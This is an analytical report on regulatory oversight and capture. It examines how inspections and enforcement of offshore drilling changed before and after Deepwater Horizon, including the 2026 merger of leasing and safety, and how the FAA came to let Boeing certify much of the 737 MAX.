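*Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005) tests whether companies can use political spending to discourage a regulator. Its theory is that heavy spending shows the agency that a company is willing to fight, so the agency watches it less closely and the company can comply less. The paper compares the NRC's inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants with their parent companies' political spending. It finds strong evidence that bigger spenders complied less yet were monitored less.

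Gordon and Hafer's evidence is about influence, and it bears more on capture than on forgetting. Their main result compares large and small donors, so it doesn't show that enforcement weakened as an accident receded into the past. Companies also choose how much to donate, so some other trait of the large donors might explain part of the difference.

They also predicted that companies with publicly visible problems would cut their political spending, but the evidence for this was weaker. If this is true, companies put the least pressure on a regulator when people are paying the most attention. Companies might start spending again once the problem is forgotten, which would look a lot like Coffee's sine curve, but this is speculation.

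### Why inspection counts can mislead

*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* explains that OSHA targets high-risk industries and workplaces, so in the raw data more inspections are associated with worse safety even if each inspection helps. A rising number of inspections might therefore mean that the regulator has become more vigilant or that the industry has become more dangerous. To get around this problem, the study uses a 1999 OSHA plan that gave priority to workplaces with injury rates above a cutoff, and compares workplaces above and below the cutoff.

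A falling count can be just as misleading. Inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration dropped sharply between 2020 and 2021. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) notes that the drop coincided with Covid-19 restrictions on travel and access to facilities. It isn't evidence that drug companies had gained influence, though on a graph it would look like a sudden collapse of oversight.

Fines can also be a misleading measure of oversight. *Regulation enforcement* examines US mines from 2004 to 2009 and finds that higher penalties did not improve safety while the inspection rate stayed the same. Accidents fell significantly when inspections increased as well. A regulator could presumably keep its fines high and still lose much of its deterrent effect by inspecting less often.

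More inspections do not always mean more safety. Liang (2023), in *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?*, found that American trucks had more accidents immediately after a roadside inspection, adding up to 1,803 extra accidents a year. Drivers who had just been inspected drove faster and neglected maintenance. The programme may still do more good than harm, since drivers who expect an inspection may take more care beforehand.

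The number of violations per inspection has the same ambiguity as the total. For a mine with average figures, Gowrisankaran and colleagues' estimates imply about 4.7 violations per inspection in the first year after a death and 4.2 in the second. The drop could mean that the mine had fewer faults or that inspectors missed more of them. A regulator could find out which by sending a second team to some of the same mines without telling it what the first had found.

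### Why a long run without disasters is weak evidence

Disasters are usually too rare for their count to replace inspections as a measure of oversight. US underground coal mines had five disasters in roughly fifteen years. If the risk stayed the same, there would still be about a 12% chance of two or fewer in the next fifteen years, and a politician could easily mistake that luck for progress. If the risk halved, there would be about an 11% chance of five or more, which would hide the improvement.

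Changes in the risk of nuclear accidents are even harder to measure. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that incidents and accidents at civil nuclear sites became significantly less frequent after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. But four years after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, there was too little data to judge whether the risk had fallen again.

Averages are especially unreliable when one accident can outweigh all the others, as the 2010 spill outweighed the previous 35 years of US offshore spills. Less than three weeks before the explosion, as Carrigan recounts, President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills". The record supported him, but it was weak evidence about the risk of a disaster. Even if the chance of a spill on the 2010 scale had been one in 12 each year, there was about a 5% chance that none would happen in those 35 years. The risk was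 probably not constant either, because a 1995 law had encouraged companies to drill in much deeper water, and safe years in shallow water were little evidence of how safe that would be.

Smaller accidents give faster feedback because they are more common. The coal mines averaged 45 minor accidents per million hours of work, against 0.3 deaths. But official figures may undercount nonfatal injuries, and minor accidents can have different causes from disasters. Four of the five mine disasters were gas explosions and the other was a collapse. A mine could prevent many injuries from falls and machinery without making either kind of disaster less likely.

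## What happened to offshore drilling oversight before and after Deepwater Horizon?

On 28 January 1969, a Union Oil well blew out in the Santa Barbara Channel, off California. Over 11 days it released about 80,000 barrels of oil, which blackened some 30 miles of beaches. The Interior Department halted drilling in the channel and tightened its rules for offshore operators. At the end of the year Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In 1978 Congress strengthened the main offshore drilling law. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021), that law requires the regulator to schedule a yearly inspection of every offshore facility and to carry out occasional unannounced inspections.

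Forty years after the spill, inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico were not reaching every facility each year, and they hardly ever arrived unannounced.

### One agency with two separate halves

When Interior Secretary James Watt put leasing, safety and royalty collection into the MMS in 1982, few people worried about a conflict of interest. A House committee blamed the previous division of duties for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Carrigan found that the most common complaint was that Watt should have put the MMS in charge of managing drilling on land too.

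The MMS was less unified than it looked. Its royalty collectors were accountants and business specialists in Colorado, while the engineers, scientists and inspectors who handled leasing and safety worked together in offices near the Gulf. The two groups shared data so poorly that royalty collection suffered. But leasing and safety were closely linked, partly because both relied on the same geological studies.

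Congress was less satisfied with the agency's revenue collection than with its oversight of wells. From 1986 through 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published 34 reports on the agency's revenue collection, seven on its management of offshore energy and eight on both. Congressional hearings were split more evenly between revenue and offshore operations, but by Carrigan's account the revenue hearings were more critical. Many of the hearings on offshore operations followed the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill, which was outside the agency's responsibilities. MMS staff could see that Congress was most likely to criticise the agency over lost royalties.

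### Cooperation and deeper water

In the early 1990s the Minerals Management Service (MMS) began to regulate more cooperatively, encouraged by the Clinton administration's campaign to "reinvent" government. It set up committees to propose rules for valuing gas and to settle disputes over leases in the Pacific. The oil industry wanted this approach, and in 1993 a group that included coastal states and environmental organisations also recommended that offshore policy be based on consensus.

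In 1995 Congress gave companies a reason to move into deeper water by passing the Deep Water Royalty Relief Act, which waived royalties on new leases in the western and central Gulf where the water was deeper than 200 metres. The waiver covered leases sold until late 2000, and companies with older leases could also get relief if they showed that drilling would not be profitable without it. Record lease sales followed in 1997 and 1998. The share of the Gulf's drilling rigs in more than 1,000 feet of water rose from 19% in 2000 to 37% in 2009.

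Carolita Kallaur, an associate director of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), argued in 2001 that collaboration with industry was especially valuable when the operating environment was entirely new. The companies did know more than anyone else about deep wells, but the agency was not building up the knowledge to check what they told it. The national commission that investigated the 2010 spill, quoted in ISHN's *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms says commission*, said that the MMS budget for leasing, environmental protection and regulation had fallen or stayed roughly flat for twenty years while deepwater drilling expanded dramatically. The commission also concluded that the Interior Department lacked the expertise to enforce its existing rules, and that it could not impose stricter ones in large part because the industry resisted.

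The MMS was slow, for example, to require safety management systems, which are plans for finding and controlling hazards across a company's operations. From the early 1990s it worked on these systems with the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, which published a voluntary standard. The MMS began preliminary work on a compulsory version in 2006 but still had not adopted one when the Deepwater Horizon exploded.

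### The gifts scandal of 2008

In September 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported on misconduct in the Royalty in Kind programme, where roughly 50 MMS employees collected royalties from companies as oil and gas instead of money. Nine of the 19 accused employees had taken gifts from the industry, including trips, parties and tickets to events. Two had sexual relationships with industry contacts, and at least one had an undisclosed second job. Three senior managers on the revenue side had helped two retired colleagues win consulting work from the agency despite restrictions on doing so.

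These people collected revenue rather than inspecting rigs or approving wells, and most of the misconduct dated from the first half of the decade. That misconduct is therefore poor evidence about the oversight of the Deepwater Horizon, though President Obama brought it up in May 2010 when explaining why he was separating drilling permits from safety enforcement.

The inspector general had found in other investigations that some inspectors accepted improper gifts and favours. In a mid-2010 survey, 11% of inspection and enforcement staff said such gifts were still prevalent at the agency.

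### The inspector general's evaluation

That survey was part of *A New Horizon* (December 2010), a report by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General and the most detailed account of how the agency worked. Investigators interviewed more than 140 employees, reviewed over 2,000 documents and sent questionnaires to nearly 400 people, of whom 235 replied. They did most of this in nine weeks, while the well was still leaking or had only just been capped. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had asked them to look for deficiencies, so the report focuses on those. The agency had only 61 inspectors, so the percentages for inspectors are based on a few dozen answers at most.

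The comparison between the two main regions is especially revealing, because both worked under the same law and the same national leadership.

| | Gulf of Mexico | Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 55 | 5 |
| Production facilities | more than 3,000 | 23 |
| Facilities per inspector | about 55 | about 5 |
| Share of inspections unannounced | under 3% | 92% |

In the Pacific, inspectors fully inspected each facility every year and made an unannounced partial inspection every other month. In the Gulf, managers had looked for ways to inspect less. From 2008, two district offices visited facilities they considered low-risk only every second year, judging risk mainly by how much oil or gas a facility produced. The agency planned to rely on the companies' own inspections in the years between, but it never required them to submit the results. Three districts also tested only a random sample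 of safety devices on each visit. Under this scheme, a low-risk facility received a complete inspection once every eight years.

A shortage of inspectors can explain the missed visits, but it can't fully explain why operators had advance warning of inspections. Coast Guard security rules required 24 hours' notice at some facilities, and helicopter pilots had to radio ahead before landing. The agency also had special notification arrangements with certain companies. Some operators stopped work until the inspector had left, so the inspector never saw the operations most likely to go wrong. Of the inspectors who answered the survey, 94% wanted more unannounced visits.

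Only 39% of inspectors at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) thought they had enough training. The agency had no certification programme, and some inspectors relied on company staff to explain the equipment they were inspecting. One inspector who had taken a course at the bureau that regulates drilling on land reported having "learned more in that 1 year than in 9 years with MMS". Most recruits had worked in the oil industry, and many had relatives in it. One inspector landed on a platform and found that the company had flown in his brother as its compliance officer. He declined to do the inspection, and a colleague took over. Other inspectors described workers pleading that they would lose a bonus or a job over a violation notice.

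Violation notices rarely led to a fine. The agency issued 2,298 of them in 2009, referred 87 for possible civil penalties, and collected money in just 20 of those cases. It collected $919,000 in penalties that year, when running a single Gulf facility could cost between $500,000 and $1 million a day. The law capped fines at $35,000 per violation per day, so a violation that killed someone in an instant could have brought a fine of only $35,000, while one company paid $800,000 for a hazard that had lasted many days.

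Inspectors could go further and shut down a piece of equipment or an entire facility until the company fixed the fault. They closed 121 facilities in 2009. But they documented only 50 follow-up inspections that year, down from 103 in 2005, and almost half the notices in the agency's database had no correction date. Some companies kept calling until they found an official who would let them restart equipment without anyone inspecting it.

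The agency was also poor at learning from accidents. Investigators checked 25 recommendations from the agency's accident reports and found evidence that it had carried out only one.

Some of these weaknesses reflected a decline in oversight. Follow-up inspections had halved in a few years, and the number of staff approving offshore work had stayed about level while their workload grew. For other weaknesses, such as the lack of formal training, there is no sign that the agency had ever done better. Still, more than 60% of respondents to the inspection survey agreed that the programme was working effectively, and the inspector general's office called the employees it had interviewed dedicated professionals.

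### How a company could depart from the rules

A departure is official permission to deviate from the regulations. The regulations allowed one when a company needed it to keep control of a well, develop a lease properly, conserve natural resources, or protect people, property or the environment. The company was supposed to explain its reasons when it applied for a drilling permit, and an engineer in the district office would decide whether to grant the departure.

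Of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf region had approved since 2005, 675 had at least one departure, or 20%.

Officials had a respectable reason for many of the exceptions they approved. A new regulation usually took two years or more, and one with an economic impact of at least $100 million could take five. Meanwhile, companies were using equipment that the existing rules were not written for. Officials could either delay a well or approve an exception, and they came to rely on exceptions instead of keeping the rules up to date.

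The regulations required companies to test blind shear rams every seven days. These blades are part of the blowout preventer, the stack of valves on top of a well, and are meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well in an emergency. The agency's engineers repeatedly let companies test them every 14 days instead. The stated reason was often that the pipe was in the way and would take time to move. Investigators could not tell whether these delays were necessary or merely convenient. Many applications, including some for deepwater wells, lacked the required justification, and the agency had no standard procedure for reviewing them.

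It was hard for the engineers to refuse requests. Requests to modify existing wells in the New Orleans district rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, largely because of hurricane damage, and the engineer handling many of them had a backlog of about 400. Companies could also call an engineer at home at night. Engineers in the Gulf had been told not to open the permit database from home for security reasons, so they took notes and made what one called an educated guess. If an engineer said no, the company could try another district. One operator did this during the 2010 drilling moratorium. The New Orleans office told it to wait, and it then got approval from the Houma office. New Orleans refused again, but the operator went ahead, and the agency shut the facility down the next day.

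In *False Sense of Security* (2011), the campaign group Oceana counted 12 departures granted to BP in the Deepwater Horizon case. That count does not show that any of them helped cause the blowout.

### Why the well blew out

President Obama set up the National Oil Spill Commission in May 2010. It placed the immediate blame on BP, which was in charge of the well; Transocean, which owned the rig; and Halliburton, which cemented the well. The underlying cause was "a single overarching failure - a failure of management", as quoted in *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (McCoy, 2011). The commissioners believed that better management would almost certainly have prevented the blowout.

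The National Oil Spill Commission told the House in January 2011 that separate risks, oversights and outright mistakes had combined to cause the blowout. People on the project had missed warning signs, failed to pass on information and underestimated the danger. The commission opened its chapter on the blowout with a remark made about the cement job a few days before the accident: "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine".

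The regulator still bears some responsibility, since its job was to make such carelessness harder. According to figures from the commission's report, cited by Weaver, deaths per hour worked in US offshore oil and gas from 2004 to 2009 were more than four times as high as in European waters. The commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. The comparison is suggestive, but the two workforces may have differed in other ways, and deaths in everyday accidents are an uncertain guide to the risk of a blowout.

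The commission's two conclusions are compatible, because a company can cause a disaster through bad management and a regulator can also fail to stop it. But the conclusions support different remedies, and the argument over the 2026 merger depends partly on which conclusion people choose to remember.

### New rules after the spill

A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the government's first responses to the disaster. At the end of May 2010 the Interior Department suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. The judge ruled that the suspension was too broad, and the department replaced it with another that had much the same effect. In June the department also ordered companies to test their blowout preventers more thoroughly, have independent experts verify them, and have their chief executives certify that operations were safe. The judge struck down that order in October because the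 department had skipped the legally required public consultation.

By then the department had a stronger replacement, a drilling safety rule published on 14 October 2010 that set stricter standards for well design and for testing blowout preventers. A second rule, published the next day, finally required companies to have safety management systems that followed the industry's own standard. Companies had until November 2011 to comply. An expanded version in 2013 gave every offshore worker the authority to stop dangerous work.

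Companies also had to estimate the worst spill a proposed well could cause and explain how they would deal with it. Before 2010, the official method for calculating a worst case assumed a blowout of at most 30 days, but the Deepwater Horizon well flowed for 87. The department approved the first new deepwater well at the end of February 2011, after the company behind it, Noble Energy, secured access to equipment for capping a runaway well on the seabed.

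Congress also approved $29 million in emergency funds within weeks of the explosion. In September 2010 the administration asked for another $91 million for 2011, including $25 million from higher inspection fees. The other $66 million would have raised the agency's budget authority by 36% over the original request.

The commission had wanted the offshore industry to fund its regulator, so that the regulator's budget would not depend on Congress each year. Former commissioners formed a group called Oil Spill Commission Action (OSCA) to press for this and their other proposals. Two years after the explosion, OSCA's *Assessing Progress* (2012) found that funding had risen but that Congress had done nothing to make the industry pay for it. Congress also had not raised the limit on what companies must pay after a spill, a limit the group considered unrealistic. A later assessment quoted by ISHN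 found that the department was carrying out reforms more slowly than in the first year and had issued only one of three rules it planned to propose in 2012. But inspections in the Gulf had risen by about 15% and were improving in quality.

### The split, and how little it changed

Salazar signed the order to break up the MMS on 19 May 2010, and the work took almost a year and a half. In June a temporary agency, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement, took over, and in October royalty collection moved to the new Office of Natural Resources Revenue. On 1 October 2011 the rest of the agency split into two bureaus. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took leasing and the review of companies' exploration plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took drilling permits and inspections.

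The split rested on the theory that officials who sold leases and brought in revenue would be reluctant to obstruct drilling. The inspector general had found some support for this, mostly in the treatment of environmental scientists. A manager warned one scientist that a finding of significant environmental harm would delay a lease sale, and that someone else would change it if he did not. Nearly a fifth of the environmental staff who answered the survey said that at some point in their careers someone had suppressed, ignored or distorted their scientific work. Yet the new structure put leasing and environmental review in the same bureau, BOEM, so it was better suited to keeping leasing from influencing inspectors than to relieving the pressure the scientists had described.

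Carrigan argues that the reorganisation changed little in practice. The royalty collectors had always worked separately, so making them a separate office mostly changed their name. Leasing and safety had been integrated before the split, and they still worked closely together after it. Both new bureaus kept their Gulf headquarters in the same New Orleans building and used the same computer system. Officials planning the split identified 49 points where the bureaus would depend on each other, and wrote procedures for sharing information. One senior official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle a problem.

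Carrigan sees a benefit in the mostly symbolic split of the MMS. Before the spill, most proposals in Congress to reorganise the agency would have kept its functions together or added to them, in order to fix royalty collection. The split satisfied the demand for action while leaving those reforms possible once the public had calmed down. This argument assumes that public opinion before the spill was the better guide. Someone who thinks people had underestimated the danger until April 2010 could equally argue that the public was wrong to calm down afterwards.

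Carrigan's evidence is also very early. Much of it is from GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), published ten months after the two bureaus opened, and the auditors said they had not judged whether the reorganisation made oversight more effective. The reorganisation had at least given safety its own director and budget. Those would matter most in disputes that staff could not settle informally, and Carrigan has little evidence about how such disputes turned out.

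GAO found that several old weaknesses remained. Correction dates were missing for about half of the violations recorded between 2000 and September 2011, so officials could not tell whether companies had fixed them promptly. The department still struggled to hire, train and keep staff, and had limited ability to identify the riskiest operations.

The commission had asked for a stronger separation. According to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, it wanted a "walled off" safety division whose head would serve a fixed term of five or six years as protection from political pressure. Under Salazar's plan, all the divisions still answered to the same senior official. The House passed a bill in July 2010 to separate leasing and safety by law, but it was never enacted, so the split still depended on an order that any later secretary could replace.

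### Later changes to the well-control rules

Successive administrations tightened, loosened and then tightened the rules on blowouts after public attention had faded. In April 2016, six years after the explosion, the Obama administration issued a well-control rule that set tougher standards for blowout preventers and required companies to monitor deepwater wells from shore in real time. The Trump administration loosened parts of the rule in May 2019. For example, it let companies use independent firms that BSEE had not approved to verify their equipment. In August 2023, the Biden administration tightened some provisions again, including by requiring companies to start investigating equipment failures within 90 days instead of 120.

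Elections seem to have mattered more for this rule than the number of years since the disaster. The strictest version came long after newspapers had lost interest, and both later revisions followed a change of president. Most of the 2016 rule survived the 2019 revision. This does not look much like Coffee's sine curve, in which a reform gradually wears away after a crisis.

### The 2026 merger

The second Trump administration decided in April 2026 to recombine offshore leasing and safety oversight in one agency. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Order 3451 on 10 July, creating the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) with immediate effect.

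The Department of the Interior gives three main reasons for the merger. Having two bureaus meant two sets of executives, computer systems and support staff, plus extra work to coordinate them. The important reforms since 2010 are in the regulations, which the merger leaves in force. And the department says reviews of the disaster traced it mainly to failures by companies, not to how the MMS was organised. The order also presents the merger as a way to advance the administration's "energy dominance" policy, which aims to increase energy production.

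The Office of Natural Resources Revenue, which collects royalties, remains independent of the new agency, the MMA, and reports to a different assistant secretary. A single director at the MMA is responsible for both leasing and safety. That director has nine months to settle the agency's structure, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement, and a year to report on efforts to expand and modernise inspections. Both deadlines fall in 2027, so the most important details are still undecided.

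Two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate the merger. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) quotes the members' concern that the department was "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight". Stevenson reported that people who had investigated the regulator around the time of the spill also warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight.

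If, as Carrigan found, staff in the two bureaus shared buildings, computer systems and daily work, the bureaus were never very separate. Ending the separation may therefore change less than critics fear and save less money than the department expects. According to the department's order, the bureaus already share offices in New Orleans, California, Alaska and the Washington area.

The department's appeal to the reviews of the disaster is weaker. The commission blamed the companies' management, but it also faulted the regulator's expertise and funding, and it recommended a safety division more independent than the one the merger has just abolished. Even if the old structure did not cause the blowout, a safety chief who doesn't answer to the head of leasing could still help prevent another.

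Staffing may matter more than either argument. Northey and Stevenson called the offshore regulator "shrunken" in an April 2026 headline, but the department's figures seem to show that inspections have increased. It reports about 11,980 for 2025, while the inspector general counted 4,892 for 2009, when there were more than twice as many structures. If both figures count the same thing, inspections per structure have risen about sixfold. They may not, because officials can record one visit to a platform as several inspections of different kinds. It would be more useful to compare how many inspectors the MMA keeps, how many of their visits are unannounced, and how often they return to check that a company has fixed a fault.

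## How did the FAA come to rely on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its checking, whereas the offshore drilling regulator employed its own inspectors, though too few of them. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

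That report is a detailed account of how the FAA approved the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", as Airline Weekly reported in *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of its evidence comes from Boeing emails and other official investigations.

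### The steps of certification

An airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's system for building it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that one particular plane is safe to fly. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company applies for a type certificate. If the plane is a new version of an existing model, the FAA may agree to amend the old certificate, and officials then examine only the changes and whatever the changes affect.
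2. The company and the FAA agree on certification plans, which set out how the company will show that each part of the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which of these its own engineers will handle and which it will delegate.
3. The company's engineers carry out tests and analyses to show that the design complies. Someone must then make a formal finding, on the FAA's behalf, that it does. For delegated work, that person can be another employee of the same company.
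4. The FAA reviews the delegated findings, concentrating on the riskiest, and issues the type certificate. A separate group of FAA officials decides how much training pilots will need.
5. The FAA adds the design to the company's production certificate.
6. An FAA inspector, or an authorised employee of the manufacturer, checks each finished plane and issues its airworthiness certificate.

The FAA remains legally responsible for the findings no matter who makes them. It intended to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything novel or critical to safety for its own engineers. But officials have to decide which work to delegate before they have studied a design closely, so they depend on the manufacturer's description of it.

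The balance can also shift during a project. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by a panel that Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao appointed after the crashes, counts 93 certification plans for the 737 MAX, of which the FAA initially delegated 35. The House committee instead counted individual tasks, of which the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane. The special committee attributes the shift to the FAA's growing confidence in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work.

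### From individual designees to company units

The FAA has delegated work to private individuals for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed "designated engineering representatives", who were either company employees or independent consultants. A contact at the FAA supervised each representative's work. Many representatives earned their salary from the company whose designs they were checking, so the conflict of interest existed before the current system.

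Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA now authorises a company, and an experienced company can appoint and supervise the members of its own ODA unit with little FAA involvement. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, whom the FAA then called authorised representatives. Boeing managers and advisers passed information between these representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that the specialists would have fewer questions to answer.

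A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees in the old system knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not make decisions as the FAA would. "That check is no longer there," the engineer said. This is one person's recollection, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation officials that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, also found that Boeing's procedures kept representatives from raising concerns freely with the agency.

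Losing its duty to promote the industry did not stop the FAA from relying more on manufacturers, and it adopted ODA nine years later. On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Critics argued that the FAA could not both promote aviation and police it, and Congress removed the duty to promote that October. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they wanted to dispel a perception of conflict and did not expect the FAA's organisation or functions to change.

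The FAA published the ODA rule on 13 October 2005, and it took effect that November. The rule expanded the range of tasks that companies could perform and made more companies eligible. The FAA finished implementing the programme in 2009, the year it authorised Boeing's unit.

In November 2011 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA had not adequately trained its engineers to enforce the rules under ODA. In January 2013 lithium batteries on two Boeing 787s overheated, and the FAA grounded the model for more than three months. Federal accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had failed to notice. After the fires, the FAA required a fireproof enclosure for the battery. One of its engineers had earlier warned managers that the battery needed one, according to a former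 colleague quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021).

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and it settled them together for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing broke the agreement. One condition barred the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit from advocating for the company, which they had apparently been doing while representing the FAA.

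The inspector general also reported in 2015 that the FAA had no reliable way to work out how many people it needed to oversee ODA. The problems its inspectors found were often minor, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan that they said would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They warned that audits months or years after a company had approved its own design were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

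Congress extended delegation in the FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on 5 October 2018. The Act required the agency to delegate fully every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual, unless a later inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. It also called for a new FAA office to oversee ODA and an expert panel to review it. The first 737 MAX crash happened 24 days after the Act became law, but the Act could not have contributed because the FAA had certified the plane on 8 March 2017.

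### How one piece of software got through

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in certain steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS took its readings from one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

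Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training. In spring 2013, a group of its employees discussed how to describe MCAS, and one recorded the concern that stressing its novelty might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to call the software MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, a system already on the 737. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, approved the plan.

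Boeing told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to regulators by name and had called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the software's existence but objects to how Boeing described it. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's inspector general, similarly found that Boeing's early briefings gave limited information and presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. FAA engineers therefore did not single it out for detailed review.

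Boeing also had evidence that an MCAS malfunction could be dangerous. Early in the programme, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The pilot's judgement mattered because, under FAA guidance, a design is unacceptable if a single failure, such as one bad sensor, could be catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew of the test, but none told the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

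In March 2016 Boeing extended its MCAS software to low-speed flight and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original limit. That same month, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight.

In June 2016 a test pilot had trouble controlling the plane's balance because MCAS kept activating. An authorised representative asked how this would affect pilots. Boeing looked into it, concluded there was no real violation of a requirement, and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the question to the FAA. Another representative asked what would happen if MCAS received false sensor readings, and colleagues largely dismissed that concern too.

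The FAA originally kept responsibility for the safety documents that covered MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing's unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, spread among groups that were not in contact. It believed that if the agency's engineers had fully understood the software, they would probably have demanded a special review, which would probably have revealed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls.

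On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots counteracted it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Maintenance errors also contributed to the Lion Air accident. The crew flying the plane the day before had regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

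In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It is hard to say how much ODA was to blame. An FAA engineer working from the same incomplete documents might also have approved the software, and a designee in the old system might also have kept quiet. But a designee with a regular FAA contact could easily have mentioned the ten-second test. The FAA's decision to delegate the MCAS documents to Boeing also depended on Boeing's own description of the software. The special committee, which defended the certification system, acknowledged that Boeing's early information played a key role in determining which parts of the plane the FAA would oversee directly.

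### Pressure on the people doing the checking

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Among respondents, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

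FAA staff felt pressure as well. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the agency's aviation safety branch, which includes the aircraft certification service. MITRE invited all 7,147 members of the branch, and 1,814 (about 25%) replied.

| Response | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| External pressure gets in the way of safety decisions | Certification service | 56% |
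| The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | Certification service | 54% |
| The FAA does not delegate certification work appropriately | Whole safety branch | 43% |
| Too few resources and people dedicated to safety | Whole safety branch | 52% |
| Comfortable reporting safety concerns | Whole safety branch | 69% |
| Front-line manager supports safety | Whole safety branch | 71% |

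These percentages may overstate the discontent, because three-quarters of the staff did not reply, unhappy employees have more reason to respond, and the survey began within a year of the second crash. It is more informative that most respondents trusted their immediate managers, while many of the complaints concerned senior leaders. One employee said companies keep "going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The House committee describes two cases consistent with this, in which senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over rudder cables on the MAX and over lightning protection on the 787.

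Pressure on the FAA continued even while the crashes were front-page news, so fading public memory can't explain all of it. After the MAX was grounded, the FAA used simulators to test how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee staff inquiry under Roger Wicker, a Republican, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### The case for delegation

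The FAA could not check everything itself without a much larger workforce. From 2013 to 2017, its certification service issued more than 1,100 data sheets for type certificates, 4,173 supplemental certificates for modified designs and 10,340 new approvals to manufacture parts. Manufacturers' engineers also know their own products better than officials do, which is why aviation authorities around the world delegate work.

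These arguments support delegation combined with capable supervision, but the FAA had little capacity to supervise. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers, only six of them senior, in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. That was about one engineer for every 62 members of Boeing's unit, and the engineers also had their own certification work. With two technical staff per Boeing model, the office might have struggled to notice a badly described piece of software even if everyone there had been sceptical of Boeing.

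Defenders also point to aviation's safety record. The special committee reported that deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, and it called the certification system "effective" and a significant contributor to that decline. The improvement is real, but this comparison exaggerates it. The 1996 figure includes the ValuJet and TWA flight 800 crashes, which together killed 340 people, and the 2019 figure leaves out the Ethiopian Airlines crash because the airline was foreign. Fatalities had also been falling for years before the FAA authorised Boeing's unit in 2009, so much of the improvement probably came from better training, maintenance and technology. In May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign regulators that US airlines had suffered one passenger death in ten years.

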